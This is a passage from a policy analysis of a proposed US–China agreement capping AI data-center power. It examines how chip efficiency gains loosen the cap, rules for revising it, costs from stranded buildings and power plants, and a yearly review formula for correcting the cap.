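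Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. With a power cap, it would instead help the limit loosen, because the cap allows more computing as chips become more efficient and either government could block a correction. A cap left unchanged between two review conferences would allow 2.7 times as much computing by the second. The 30-day power would help with a sudden jump in efficiency but not with steady gains, since either government could let the correction lapse. The same institutions could run a power cap if the technical body set a new cap each year, which took effect unless both council members rejected it.

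Existing laws let a single authority revise thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware (European Commission, *Article 51*). Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the Commission can do so without full approval by Parliament, and argue that regulators need such powers because AI changes so quickly.

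California's Department of Technology assesses the definitions in the state's frontier AI law every year and recommends updates, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) likewise recommends reviewing computing thresholds at least once a year. No authority can make such decisions for both the US and China, so a treaty between them has to rely more on its default.

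### Stranded buildings and power plants

Operators will object that cutting the cap leaves expensive buildings idle. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million, or more than 5% of its total value.

But a site delayed for a year provides no computing to sell during that time, while a constant-compute schedule leaves operators with the same computing as before if they replace chips at the assumed pace. They lose the use of some buildings, transformers and cooling equipment, which usually outlast the chips, but they can close their oldest sites first because the cap applies to each party as a whole. A government that wanted support from industry would probably still have to pay for part of these losses.

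Lowering the cap would also create a problem for power plants. The research institute EPRI projects that the US will add 6.6 to 13.7 gigawatts of natural gas capacity a year from 2025 to 2030 to meet rising demand, according to Power Magazine. If US AI data centers use about 22 gigawatts, as estimated earlier, a 29% cut would free about 6 gigawatts in the first year, slightly less than the low end of EPRI's annual projection. Utilities could respond by building less, but plants already under construction would lose some of their expected customers.

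The Dutch bank ING suggests that power and storage built for data centers could support local energy systems, according to Semafor's *AI buildout reshapes global energy grids*. This helps where a plant has a good connection to the grid, but elsewhere someone has to pay for the unused plant. Technology companies pledged in March 2026 to pay more of their data centers' energy costs, but Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) reports that the pledge contains no specific new policies and leaves much to state and local regulators. A treaty that cuts power use should therefore settle who pays for unused plants before the first cut.

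Wenger argues on Continuations that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so a slowdown would give revenue time to catch up with investment. Wenger expects the stock market to fall but prefers a managed correction now to a worse one later. This argument supports stopping new construction more than shutting down capacity that companies have already paid for.

### Refusal by either side

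China has strong reasons to refuse a common schedule. It added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and will add more than 3.4 terawatts over the next five years, almost six times as much as the US, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race*. A power cap limits the resource that China can expand most easily. Common cuts would also reduce how much computing a fleet of Ascend chips could do if the chips' efficiency grew more slowly than Nvidia's.

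The reply is that China would fall further behind without a cap, because Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing capacity each year as Huawei. If both countries had the same cap, set at the American level, cuts to it would also not affect China for several years. This reply is weaker if Chinese leaders expect to solve their chip shortage soon, since the cuts would then reach them just as they had enough chips to use their electrical power.

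The US has the opposite objection, that separate schedules would stop its lead in efficiency from becoming a larger lead in computing. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of the agreement they propose, but accept it because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. That argument will not persuade a government that considers its rival a greater danger than AI.

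A compromise between the two schedules is possible. Suppose the caps start equal, and the US cuts its cap by 29% a year while China cuts by 23%, halfway between 29% and the 17% that would keep an Ascend fleet's computing constant. After five years, the US cap would be 186 megawatts per starting gigawatt and China's would be 271. The ratio of US to Chinese computing would rise from 2.3 to about 3.5, instead of to 5 if both cut by 29%. China would lose a third of its computing instead of more than half. Inspectors would still need to know which chips China was using.

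### Whether a cap speeds up its own erosion

A power cap makes efficient chips more valuable, so it may encourage the research that loosens the cap. To counter this, the draft agreement restricts research on more efficient AI chips, partly because a data center that uses less electricity is easier to hide. The restriction would be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the most important hardware companies employ about a million people, and suggest monitoring the companies rather than individuals.

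The choice of revision rule also affects the incentive to develop more efficient chips. A party keeps all the extra computing it gets from better chips if the cap stays unchanged, but loses that gain at the next revision if its cap follows a separate schedule that tracks its own chips. This ratchet, which Weitzman described, is a drawback in a factory, but here it would discourage research that the cap-setter does not want. Common cuts preserve more of the incentive, because a party loses computing if its chips improve too slowly to offset the cut. No rule would remove the incentive entirely, since companies would still want to save on electricity and sell chips to countries outside the agreement.

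### When a temporary cap needs no correction

A short agreement may end before erosion matters. If the parties can tolerate computing growing by some factor, a fixed cap stays within that tolerance for

years = ln(tolerance) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

The last column adds a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, and so applies to parties that care about capability rather than computing.

| Tolerated growth | 30% a year | 40% a year | 50% a year | 40% plus algorithms |
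|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.9 years | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 years | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 times | 2.6 years | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 5.3 years | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 8.8 years | 6.8 | 5.7 | 1.6 |

A two-year cap therefore needs no correction if the parties can accept a doubling of computing. They could also halve the cap at the start, so that computing returns to its original level only at the end of the two years. Slow replacement of chips can extend these periods. In the earlier example of a young fleet, computing takes about four years to double.

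The objection fails if the agreement is likely to be extended. Scher and colleagues warn that even a five-year pause might be too short to make superintelligence safe. A temporary cap should therefore require any extension to start with a correction for the efficiency gained by then.

### A yearly review

The review works with a common schedule of 29% cuts or with separate ones. At signing, the parties record each starting cap and the performance per watt of the best chips that the cap's holder can obtain, or that either party can obtain if the schedule is common. Each year, a technical body collects:

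1. Meter readings of IT power at every declared site, including peaks.
2. The number and exact version of the chips each party has installed. The draft agreement already asks for a register of large clusters every 90 days, with the type, quantity and location of their chips.
3. The performance per watt of the best available systems, with networking included, in each agreed number format and on a fixed set of AI tasks.
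4. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The review cannot offset rapid software progress, but this shows when a power cap no longer limits what the parties care about.

It then calculates how much computing each cap allows relative to the start:

allowed computing = (cap now ÷ starting cap) × (efficiency now ÷ starting efficiency)

A result of 1 means no change. The technical body repeats the calculation with fleet-average efficiency and measured power to see how much computing the parties actually have and how much of the growth is still to come.

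| Allowed computing | Result of the review |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.25 | The scheduled cut goes ahead |
| Above 1.25 | The cap falls to the level that returns the result to 1, and the parties recalculate the yearly cut |
| Below 0.8 | The parties skip the next cut |

Each outcome takes effect unless both governments agree on a different one. The limits of 0.8 and 1.25 are a judgment, set wide enough that ordinary forecast errors don't trigger a change. With 29% cuts, efficiency growth of 30% or 50% a year would first trigger a change at the fourth review, and growth of 20% or 60% would do so at the second.

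Suppose a 1,000-megawatt cap had started in 2024 with Nvidia's GB200 rack as its baseline. After two cuts, it would be 510 megawatts in 2026. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack is 2.06 times as efficient as the GB200 in FP8, so the result would be 0.51 × 2.06 = 1.05 and the next cut would go ahead. In BF16, the result would be 0.48 and the cuts would pause.

The parties therefore have to settle the number format before the first review. The draft agreement counts operations as 16-bit equivalents or in the format used, whichever gives the higher number. A review could use whichever agreed format shows the larger gain. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regularly updating accounting standards as well as thresholds, so the parties should expect to add formats and recalculate the baseline each time.

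Two further rules would cover sudden jumps in efficiency and missing data. If inspectors find a chip at least twice as efficient as the best one in the last review, the technical body would repeat the calculation immediately. If a party withholds its inventory, the technical body would assume that the party has filled its cap with the best chips on the market. For the Ascend fleet in the earlier example of separate schedules, this assumption would lower the fifth-year cap from 402 megawatts to about 80, which would give the party a strong reason to let inspectors in.
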